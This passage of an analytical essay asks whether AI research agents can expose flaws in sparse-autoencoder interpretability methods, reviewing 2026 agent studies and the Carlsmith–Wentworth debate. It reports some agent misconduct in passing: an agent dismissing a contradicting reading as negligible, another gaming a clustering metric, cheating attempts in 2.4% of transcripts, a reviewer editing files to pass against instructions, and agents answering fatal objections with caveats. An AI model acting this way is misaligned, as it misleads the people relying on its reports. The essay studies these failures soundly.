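The agents came close to the experts at finding latents that respond to a concept and did much worse at finding ones that cause the model to express it. This fits the earlier finding that the effect of strengthening a latent often doesn't match the text that activates it.

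Part of the overall gap comes from the scoring. The expert latent always scores 100 on Rank because the formula compares it with itself. On the Portuguese task in layer 9, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a latent that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's (88.8 against 85.0). The latent still scored only 64.2 overall, against 95.0 for the expert's, because its Rank score was 3.97. The Rank formula is 200r / (s + r), where r is the expert latent's average position and s is the submitted latent's, so a score of 3.97 means that s is about 49 times r. Whether a weak but clean latent is a worse answer depends on its intended use.

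The agents' mistakes are more revealing than the averages. On the same task, Claude Opus 5 devised a good test by writing matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then submitted a latent with a strength of 4.50 on the English sentence and 3.81 on the Portuguese one, and scored 13.9 overall. GLM-5.2 chose a latent for clinical symptoms that reached a strength of 70.25 on a medical history containing no symptoms, and dismissed that reading as negligible in its report.

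On the "cat" task, however, Opus 5 found a candidate latent that was active on sentences about cats, tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and rejected it because it responded to the letters "cat". Agents can therefore question a single latent when they have a test that could rule it out, though they don't do so reliably.

The task gives agents no way to question the dictionary. Every investigation ends with the number of one latent, so an agent can't answer that the dictionary has no latent for the concept or has split it over several. Even the expert latents reached only 57.75 out of 100 on steering. A sceptic would want to know whether some direction outside the dictionary does better, as one computed from average activations did in *AxBench*. The researchers list multiple latents and open-ended questions as future work. Agents based on generally stronger models also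 did better on this task (rank correlation 0.80), so the gap to the experts may shrink, but a perfect score would not be evidence that an agent questions a bad dictionary.

### Agents that trust their metric

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents ran more than 220 experiments on Amazon's book recommendations. One agent did not object to its goal when it had the chance.

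In one of the researchers' two systems, a single agent adjusted a network that sorts books into nested clusters. Its main metric, weighted coherence, was the average similarity of books within a cluster at three levels, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent found that it could raise coherence by creating more clusters, but this broke the deeper levels into clusters containing a single book, which are useless for browsing. The engineers had to add a limit and a measure of usability. Even then, none of the 15 runs met all three criteria at once, and the researchers concluded that the criteria conflicted. They write that the agent "never questions whether it is the right metric" or whether the targets are feasible.

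Agents face the same temptation in SAE research. An agent told to raise label scores could do so by enlarging the dictionary, if Heap and colleagues are right that latents in larger dictionaries are easier to label. Nine latents for coloured shapes would get excellent labels, but the agent could not tell from the score that the model has six concepts.

In Amazon's other system, one agent wrote the training code and a second repaired it before it ran. When the best score had barely moved for five rounds, a third agent, the Criticizer, issued one new strategic direction. Chandran and colleagues believe that without the Criticizer, the first agent would have gone on combining the same compressed data indefinitely. The system ended up recommending the book a customer bought next 1.82 times as often as the engineers' own version.

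The critic helped with stagnation, but it steps in only when the metric stalls. A critic of this kind would not have stepped in while the clusters were breaking up, because the score was still rising. The clustering system had no critic, and people redirected it by hand. The researchers say that their design only partly mitigates fixation on a metric. To catch a score that rises for a bad reason, a critic would need a different task, such as explaining how the score might rise without the result getting better.

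Other systems apply this kind of scrutiny at the start. In *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), agents turn a researcher's brief into an experiment with its own evaluation program, and separate agents review the design before the search begins. During the search, the program gives each candidate a single score, which agents compete to raise. The reviewing agents can catch a metric that departs from the brief, but they will probably miss a mistaken assumption in the brief itself.

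In August 2026, Anthropic reported on automated researchers that had more freedom to choose a method. Claude Opus 4.8 had to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models, as measured by public benchmarks. It searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, trained the model and tested it. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed, so improving a model from 60 to 94 out of 100 closes 85% of the gap.

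Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. On deception it averaged 85%, while six human safety researchers averaged 20%. The researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, so Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison. The best methods also worked on benchmarks Claude hadn't seen and on larger models.

The agents mostly used methods already favoured in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents may have chosen it because it is the best technique available, or because they take a field's approach as given and refine it, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right. An agent monitoring about 1,600 transcripts found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). Cheating on a benchmark to get a better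 score is very different from asking whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

Anthropic's team chose the problem in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) because it suits automated research, since public benchmarks can serve as a proxy for success. They contrast it with problems that are harder to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't report. Determining whether SAE latents match a model's concepts is closer to these harder-to-supervise problems.

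### Agents that choose their own method

If agents didn't question the method only because their tasks were narrow, they should do better when they can choose how to answer a research question. Two studies from 2026 gave agents that choice, and the results are discouraging.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks built from published papers in seven scientific fields. Each task gives the agent the earlier findings and the open problem, but not the paper's solution. In 70 of the tasks, the agent gets no feedback on its progress. Some tasks come from papers that overturned a consensus. The researchers ran eight combinations of model and software and collected 800 complete records, including code, data and logs.

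They sorted the failures into 45 patterns and traced them to one weakness, the lack of a "metacognitive loop". They mean that agents don't adequately check their results against their evidence, revise what doesn't hold up, or question whether their approach was sound. The same patterns appeared with all eight combinations. The failure to question the approach is close to the fourth premise, and the usual excuse that the method was assigned doesn't apply, because the agents had chosen it themselves.

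The finding depends on an AI judge, which the researchers checked against human experts on 50 records. Agreement on individual patterns was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was weaker on failures that leave no trace in a file, such as an agent not questioning its approach, and the researchers report the patterns in one group, "Cognitive Depth & Adaptability", with lower confidence. They didn't test whether different instructions or a critic agent would have helped.

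Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied two cases in much more depth. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 in model credits, and computing resources for experiments. The original papers' authors reviewed the agent's two papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions.

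The instructions told these agents to send drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers found later. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that, although more than half of the credits were left at the end. Having a critic is therefore not enough to make an agent change direction. At Amazon, the critic's direction became part of the instructions for the next experiment, but an agent writing a paper could respond to a fatal objection by adding a sentence about limitations.

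The agents also rejected ideas on poor evidence. They tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Chanin's buggy round was a smaller example of the same problem. If an agent did report that SAEs had failed, people would need to check whether its experiment could have produced any other result.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, adds some support. In it, agents often took limited checks as proof that they had finished, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. Every submission was incomplete or fell short of what scientists would accept, even with up to five attempts.

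### Agents told to check interpretability results

Agents do better when their task is to find faults. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reviews interpretability research by running it. Of the 30 projects they gave it, ten were agents' replications of published work, ten were agents' answers to open questions, and ten were code from human researchers. The agent checked whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, repeated the experiments, and tried the findings on new models or data.

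Human experts using the same checklist found 87 failures. The reviewing agent found 67 of these (77%) and another 51 that the experts had missed. In one replication, the agent doing the work had tested a metric on only the first 20 examples without saying so. In one open-ended project, an agent claimed to have found the parts of a model that deal with unanswerable questions. The reviewing agent pointed out that disabling those parts had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random ones, which contradicts the claim. The human expert had written only that the justification was insufficient.

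The second example matters here because the reviewer used a random baseline to refute an interpretability claim, the kind of comparison that Heap and colleagues made for label scores. The random test was already in the project's results, but the reviewer noticed what the result meant and the agent that had produced it did not.

The reviewing agent missed 20 failures that human experts found, mostly involving interpretation and scope. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had one expert reviewer. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited a project's files so that it would pass, despite instructions not to. When the researchers stopped the agent from running code, its agreement with the experts fell from more than 80% to about 45%.

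In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent redo six published analyses of circuits, which are groups of model components that carry out a task together. The agent designed its own experiments to find out what each component does, and in most cases it roughly agreed with the published account. It disagreed about one component of Pythia 160M that earlier researchers had called a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues then tested the component on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

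In this case, an agent's experiments cast doubt on a label that human experts had published, and people followed it up. But the error was in the label, and finding it did not require anyone to question the tools. The study also exposed a problem with using agents to replicate well-known work. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, seemed to remember at least one of the published analyses, so when the agent agrees with the literature, it might be recalling a result rather than confirming it. An agent that has read hundreds of papers built on SAEs might reproduce their assumptions for the same reason.

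To avoid this problem, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli et al., 2026) tests an agent on 84 small circuits with known functions. The agent states a hypothesis about a component, writes down which result would refute it, runs the experiment and starts again if the hypothesis fails. Using the best model for each measure, the agent chose the right category for 79% of components and described the whole task correctly for 83% of circuits. The stronger models usually started from reasonable hypotheses, and their failures came later, from incomplete tests and code that didn't run. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's code executions finished without an error.

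These agents all check results obtained with interpretability methods but keep the methods themselves fixed. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) goes a little further, because one of its agents checks whether a conclusion still holds when the method, data or model changes. This check could expose a finding that holds only when SAEs are used. But the experiments draw on a library of 32 existing methods, and people set the objectives and the criteria for success. Swapping methods would not test an assumption that all the relevant methods share, such as the idea that concepts are directions.

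Researchers can also test a method by comparing agents that have it with agents that don't. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, researchers found no clear gain from giving agents current interpretability tools. These included the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. If agents with SAE latents did no better at uncovering a model's hidden goal than agents without them, that would count against the practical value of SAEs, whatever the agents wrote about the method.

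### What an agent's silence can show

An agent's failure to question a method is evidence about the agent only if the task gave it a way to do so:

| Experiment | What people fixed in advance | What a result could count against |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on SynthSAEBench | The planted features and the scores | An SAE design |
| SAEScientist-Bench | The dictionary and the concept | One latent |
| Amazon's clustering system | The metric | A configuration, unless the agent objected to the metric unasked |
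| Anthropic's automated researchers | The benchmarks | A training technique |
| The 100 research tasks | The question and the unsolved problem | The agent's own approach |
| Kirgis and colleagues' two cases | The question | The agent's own approach |
| Reviewing interpretability projects | The checklist | A project's claims |

In the first four experiments, a competent agent would not comment on the method, and neither would most people. A contractor hired to improve a benchmark score doesn't usually object that the benchmark rests on a false theory of concepts. The two studies of open-ended research are better evidence for the premise, since agents there stuck with failing approaches they had chosen themselves. The reviewing agent is evidence against a strong version of the premise, because it refuted claims that had been accepted in the work it reviewed.

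All of this fits a weaker version of the premise. Agents rarely question a method unprompted, but they can find real faults when told to look, and their verdicts need checking whether they approve or reject the method. It is unclear how much people differ from agents in this, because Fei and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues tested only agents.

An experiment could test whether agents fail to report a flaw because of their instruction or because of the agents themselves, by changing only the instruction. Each of 40 agents would receive an SAE with a shuffled decoder, damage that doesn't show up in label scores but does show up in causal editing. Half would be told to raise the label score, and half to find out whether the latents match anything the model uses. Both groups would have the same tools, including one for strengthening latents. If one agent in the first group and fifteen in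 the second reported the damage, the first group's failure to report it would come mostly from the instruction. If hardly any in either group did, the failure would come from the agents. A third group could receive an intact SAE, to measure how often agents report damage that isn't there. Human researchers could take the same test.

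## Whether only human conceptual work exposes errors in a paradigm

The argument's fifth premise is that human conceptual work is what exposes errors in a paradigm. For example, an agent can test an SAE with a shuffled decoder, but David Chanin first had to think of shuffling the decoder. If the premise is true, a field that hands its research to agents loses its means of finding such errors. Whether it is true depends on what counts as conceptual work and on how people found the weaknesses of SAEs.

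### Research that experiments can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, by how people can check the results. They can check *empirical* research with experiments or with formal methods such as proofs. These methods help little with *conceptual* research, which people have to judge by thinking about it. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith adds that philosophy is only one part of conceptual research.

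This distinction doesn't depend on how difficult the thinking is. Carlsmith calls relativity "a giant conceptual breakthrough" but doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check it against predictions and mathematics.

Most questions about SAEs are empirical in this sense. For example, anyone can train two SAEs with different seeds and compare them. Whether a language model has a definite set of concepts is closer to a conceptual question, since people would first have to agree on what counts as a concept.

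In a talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith says he wants to automate empirical alignment research first. He thinks people have a good record of judging ordinary science and a worse one with philosophy and futurism, so they could tell whether an agent's empirical work was good. Agents could then do a great deal of work on ways of judging conceptual research.

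For example, suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They could train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2 for evidence of how well it would do on level 3. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong page objected that the AI might learn to produce answers that look good to people. It would then pass at levels 1 and 2 but fail at level 3, where nobody could tell that its answers were wrong.

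SAEs matter to this plan because Carlsmith says automated empirical research should improve transparency, meaning tools for looking inside a model. If agents spent years refining a transparency tool with a paradigm-level error, people would use that tool to judge the conceptual work. The plan therefore needs empirical research to catch its own mistaken assumptions.

### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, doubts that it would. He replied to Carlsmith with an example from biology. He had wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb small signalling molecules after releasing them, but some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10.

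Wentworth thinks the shorter figure comes from timing how quickly the molecules leave the gap between two cells and assuming they leave because the cells reabsorb them. If they mostly drift out instead, the experiment would have accurately measured drifting, and it would be wrong to describe the result as reabsorption.

He then imagines Emma, a researcher who does only what she can test. She repeats both experiments and gets the same two numbers. She tries other methods, finds that most agree on 10 milliseconds, and concludes that biology is messy and results depend on the method. It never occurs to her that one of the experiments measures something else. Wentworth calls that kind of thought "conceptual", and he thinks ordinary science depends on it.

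Label scores would have misled Emma too. When Chanin scored the same latents five times, the average hardly changed, so repeating the measurement would only have reassured Emma. She would have needed to test whether a label score measures anything about the model, for example by shuffling the decoder.

Carlsmith accepted that ordinary science takes a lot of conceptual *thinking*. But he answered that if an agent suggested that the molecules drift away, people could probably design an experiment to check, so this isn't conceptual *research*. He also expects companies to work hard on making AI good at such thinking, because they want to automate biology and physics as well.

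Wentworth answered that if a model names an important idea missing from a paper, he can usually check it, but he can't check a model's assurance that the paper looks fine. He reports that models already give him such assurances, praising an analysis that contains a basic confusion. Another commenter suggested a lower bar, that an agent should be not much worse than human researchers at raising important points. That is the right comparison for the fifth premise, because people overlook things too.

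Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing what share of a later catch is marked. The same calculation can help estimate how many failures both the human experts and the reviewing agent missed in the reviews of interpretability projects by Bai and colleagues. The experts found 87 failures, and the agent found 67 of those, or 77%, plus 51 others. If all 51 are real and the agent finds 77% of failures in general, its total of 118 implies about 153 failures altogether. The experts and the agent found 138 between them, so both would have missed about 15.

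The estimate assumes that a failure one reviewer misses is no harder for the other to find. A mistaken belief shared by a whole field violates this assumption, because the experts hold it and the agent learned it from their papers. The true number missed would then be higher than 15, by an amount the calculation can't measure.

An unstated assumption can also show up in ordinary data. In *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* (2022), Wentworth describes testing changes to a company's sign-up page, which occasionally moved the click-through rate by about 10%. One week, he noticed that daily sign-ups varied more than he could explain. He found in the server logs that the site slowed down during busy periods. A delay of 0.3 seconds cut click-through by 30%, and a delay of seconds cut it by more than 80%.

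None of the planned tests covered speed. Wentworth found the problem because he noticed an odd number and kept investigating it. An agent can compute the variance of daily sign-ups, and it might notice that the figure is too high. But it would also have to spend time on a question nobody had assigned, and the agents in the open-ended studies of 2026 were bad at that.

### How each weakness came to light

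The weaknesses of SAEs are a better test of the premise than a single anecdote. The last column of the table is a judgement based on what research agents managed in 2026.

| Weakness | Who reported it | Kind of work | Could an agent have done it if told to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday latents form a circle | Engels and colleagues, 2024 | Searching for clusters and reading examples | Probably |
| Latents skip some of their cases | Chanin and colleagues, 2024 | Baseline with known answers, then a mathematical argument | Yes |
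| Larger dictionaries split latents differently | Leask and colleagues, 2025 | Comparing dictionaries | Yes |
| A new seed gives a different dictionary | Paulo and Belrose, 2025 | Repeated run | Yes, easily |
| Label scores barely separate trained from random networks | Heap and colleagues, 2025 | Null test | Yes |
| SAE probes lose to linear probes on harmful requests | Smith and colleagues, 2025 | Baseline | Yes |
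| A high average label score can hide unreadable latents | Smith and colleagues, 2025 | Mathematical argument | Probably |
| Latents may describe the activations rather than the model | Apollo Research, 2025 | Conceptual argument | It could write one, but people would struggle to judge it |
| SAEs reconstruct well but miss planted features | Korznikov and colleagues, 2026 | Planted ground truth | Yes |
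| Label scores ignore the decoder | Chanin, 2026 | Null test with a damaged SAE | Yes |

Nearly all of these came from experiments or short calculations that a competent agent could carry out. Only the Apollo argument is conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, and it settled the least, since Apollo offered it as a warning.

The table has a selection problem. It lists only weaknesses that somebody found, and people are more likely to find and publish weaknesses that tests reveal. It would omit a flaw in SAEs that only hard thinking could expose if nobody had done that thinking. The table is therefore good evidence that tests expose many serious errors, but poor evidence that they expose all of them.

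It also covers only carrying out the tests. Somebody had to recognize that each test was needed, which is the part of the work Wentworth has in mind. For several rows, though, the idea already existed. Changing the random seed is routine in machine learning, comparing a new method with a simple one is standard advice, and Elhage and colleagues had trained networks on artificial features in 2022.

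The idea of shuffling the decoder follows from the definition of a label score, which depends only on the encoder. Anyone who checked whether the definition involves the decoder could have predicted Chanin's result without running an experiment.

Choosing a good test took more thought in other cases. Chanin and colleagues needed a task like identifying a word's first letter to show that the latent for S failed to activate on "short". Before comparing SAEs with linear probes, the DeepMind team had to decide that usefulness mattered more than reconstruction.

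SAEs at first did well on two of the tests that later proved most damaging. In 2023, label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and early GPT-2 SAEs trained with different seeds largely agreed. Both results got much worse when researchers used larger models or dictionaries and replaced the older kind of SAE with TopK SAEs. Finding these problems required repeating tests that SAEs had already passed, which takes persistence more than insight.

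People also had to interpret the results, which was harder to do by rule. Wentworth's default assumption about empirical machine learning papers is that their authors "Are Not Measuring What They Think They Are Measuring". He applied it to a paper that seemed to support a hypothesis close to his own research, and judged the paper probably irrelevant. The same suspicion applies to results against SAEs. Sam Marks accepted the DeepMind team's numbers but disputed what sparse probing measures. An agent that ran the experiment correctly would not have settled that dispute.

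Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay says that some scientists see what is going on early, from hints and indirect evidence, and then gather increasingly direct evidence until everyone else has to agree, as happened with plate tectonics. On this account, the conceptual work comes first and the tests are mainly for persuading others. This fits SAEs fairly well, since people had raised philosophical objections to the idea of a "feature" for some time, but a table of AUROC scores got the field's attention.

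### Saliency maps and the aether

Saliency maps are the closest precedent for the null tests on SAEs. When a classifier recognises a bird, its saliency map might trace the bird's outline. Researchers judged many saliency methods partly by whether the maps looked sensible.

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps each time. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal. Maps from simple gradients and Grad-CAM did, but those from guided backpropagation, a 2014 method, hardly changed even when the later layers were random. The guided backpropagation maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using any network.

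The test took only a few lines of code once somebody asked what a saliency map would look like if the network had learned nothing. It required no new theory of explanation, and an agent told to check saliency methods could have run it. But people had been looking at convincing maps for about four years, and nobody felt much need to check them because they looked sensible. A map that traces a bird's outline looks right to a person whether or not the network used the outline.

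Some saliency methods passed the test, so it discredited particular methods and not saliency maps in general. SAEs are in a similar position, except that the measures that held up better, such as causal editing on a shuffled SAE, are ways of testing a dictionary, not alternative kinds of dictionary.

Physicists once thought that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and a null result wasn't enough to expose the error. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so an aether wind should blow past it. In 1887, Michelson and Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along two perpendicular arms and brought them back together to form a pattern of light and dark fringes. A wind would delay one half slightly more than the other, so turning the apparatus by 90 degrees would swap the delays and shift the fringes.

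The expected shift, in fringes, was

2Lv² / (λc²)

where L is the length of the light's path along each arm, v the speed of the wind, c the speed of light and λ the wavelength. With L = 11 metres, v/c = 1/10,000 and λ = 550 nanometres, this comes to 0.4 of a fringe. They saw less than 0.02.

Michelson and Morley wanted to measure the Earth's motion through the aether, not to refute the aether. This was normal science in Kuhn's sense, and an agent with the same goal could have obtained the same result. FitzGerald in 1889 and Lorentz in 1892 then repaired the theory by proposing that objects shrink slightly in the direction of motion, by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²). For an 11-metre path, the contraction is about 55 nanometres, exactly enough to cancel the expected shift.

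The repaired theory agreed with the experiment, so the experiment alone couldn't count against it. In 1905 Einstein derived the same contraction from two general principles without needing an aether. The account of space and time behind Lorentz's formulas changed, but the formulas survived almost intact, which fits the point in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) of Kuhn that many facts pass from one paradigm to the next with only slight translation.

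So the fifth premise conflates exposing an error, which took a careful measurement, with replacing the theory, which took very rare conceptual work. The SAE field has plenty of such measurements but no agreed replacement theory, and the DeepMind team moved to practical tasks instead of developing a new theory of what networks represent. Merging concepts less often in a Matryoshka SAE may be a real improvement or a patch like Lorentz's contraction, and an absorption score can't show which it is.

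### The human record

People did the conceptual work on SAEs from the start, and they were slow to expose errors. *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in October 2023, and the DeepMind team published its negative results 17 months later. The tests with frozen and shuffled parts came in 2026, more than two years after the method became popular. In the meantime, researchers released hundreds of SAEs and spent much of their effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

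Some of the delay is understandable, because good public dictionaries for larger models and cheap labelling arrived only in 2024. But cost can't explain all of it. Shuffling a decoder takes minutes and needs no training. Labelling and scoring 5,000 latents for a null test would have cost about $670 at the price EleutherAI gave for earlier methods, about 13 cents per latent.

The more likely reason is that people had little motive to look. Researchers who had built SAEs wanted them to work, and some later admitted that their own early results had fooled them. A new kind of SAE with a better score was enough for a paper, but a check that came out as expected was not. Readable latents were also persuasive, as saliency maps were, because a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge looks like a concept to anyone who reads it.

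Agents inherit some of this. They learn from the same papers, and in Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, 98% of the proposals on sycophancy used one published technique. But agents have no careers invested in SAEs, and they don't need to be persuaded to run unglamorous checks. People were slow to run these checks, but they could decide to do so without being asked, which agents have rarely done.

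### A field automated in 2023

If agents as able as those of 2026 had taken over most SAE research in October 2023, with people setting goals and reading summaries, they might have exposed the method's weaknesses earlier, depending on how much of their effort went into trying to break it. The models of 2023 couldn't have done this work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human researchers ran 100 experiments a month and 3 of them were attempts to refute the paradigm. Agents run 2,000, or 20 times as many. If the share of refutation attempts stays at 3%, there are 60 a month and weaknesses surface much sooner. If people direct the agents to raise scores instead and the share drops to 0.1%, there are 2, and the field learns more slowly than before. The break-even share is 0.15%, so on this reckoning automation hides errors only if the share of refutation attempts falls by a larger factor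 than output rises.

A fall that large is possible because agents told to improve a metric spend nearly all their effort on it. Amazon's clustering agent, for example, kept raising coherence until engineers stopped it.

Automated research would probably still have exposed some weaknesses sooner. Agents optimising SAEs would train thousands of them, and differences between seeds would be visible in their logs. They would also have reached large dictionaries and TopK sooner, and encountered the instability that small L1 dictionaries didn't show. The random-network test passed in 2023 on a one-layer model, but agents told to rerun every old check on every new model would have found the failure as soon as the models were big enough. The larger Pythia models were already public.

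Other weaknesses would have been found later. Absorption doesn't show up in the passages that activate a latent, so agents trying to raise label scores would have had no reason to check whether the latent missed "short". The weekday circle yields seven excellent labels, so the scores would not have revealed the circle. Agents rewarded for label scores would also have had no reason to shuffle the decoder, since shuffling doesn't change the score. The comparison with linear probes on harmful requests came from people asking whether their work was useful, a question that is easy to postpone when a field's scores are rising.

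The fifth premise is therefore false as it stands. Tests that agents could carry out exposed most of the known weaknesses, and people left several of them unexamined for a year or more. A weaker version holds up better: someone has to decide that a successful method is worth trying to break, and then interpret the result. People have done nearly all of that work so far, but the evidence doesn't show that only they can.

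### Safeguards that do not depend on who does the thinking

If the weak point is a decision that people make late and agents seldom make, researchers can try to make it in advance.

One way to expose errors in a paradigm is to write down, before a project starts, which result would end it. In 2024 a team might have written that it would stop using SAEs to detect harmful requests if a probe on the SAE's reconstruction scored more than 0.02 below a probe on the activations on unfamiliar prompts and after fine-tuning. The gap turned out to be 0.039, so nobody would have needed to argue about whether SAEs had come close enough.

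A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gives a reason for doing this in public. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many experts claimed afterwards to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. The commenter proposes that two experts who disagree should find an experiment on which they predict different results, have a mixed team run it, and agree beforehand that whoever predicted wrongly will concede. Marks and Neel Nanda, who disagreed about what the DeepMind result meant, would have been good candidates. They would have had to do the conceptual work of settling what sparse probing measures before seeing the scores, and that work usually comes too late.

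A written criterion would also constrain agents. When AI reviewers raised serious objections, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied added caveats and carried on. Caveats wouldn't get an agent past a threshold that someone else enforces. But a criterion only ends the line of work it covers. Michelson and Morley's result differed from a precise prediction by a factor of at least 20, yet physicists could keep the aether by changing the theory. A useful criterion would also cover repairs, for example by requiring that any change to the method predict something new.

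A laboratory or funder could address the problem of motive by reserving a fixed share of its budget for people or agents whose only job is to find cases where a method's scores stay high when they should fall. In the invented field above, reserving 3% would have maintained 60 refutation attempts a month, however much of the remaining effort went into raising scores.

If only successful refutations earn money, refuters will exaggerate, as Korznikov and colleagues did when they wrote that their restricted SAEs "match" trained ones. It would be better to pay for any well-designed test, whatever it finds, and to require proof that a sound method would pass it. On one of the measures that Chanin examined, a perfect dictionary scored below some trained SAEs, so a refutation of SAEs based on that measure would also have rejected the perfect dictionary.

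The last safeguard is to run rival methods in parallel, so that researchers have alternatives when one fails. Agents make this easier, because a group that once had enough people for only one approach can now try several.

The competing methods have to differ on the assumption in doubt. Linear probes were the main competitor to SAEs, and they exposed weak dictionaries. But an ordinary linear probe also looks for a single direction, so comparing the two can't show that a concept is a circle or a curved surface. A method that fits curved surfaces could. Bowkis and colleagues warn about research results that share an assumption, and a single language model designing all the methods could create the same problem by building the same assumption into each. People can reduce that risk by choosing the assumptions themselves and leaving the agents to work out each method.
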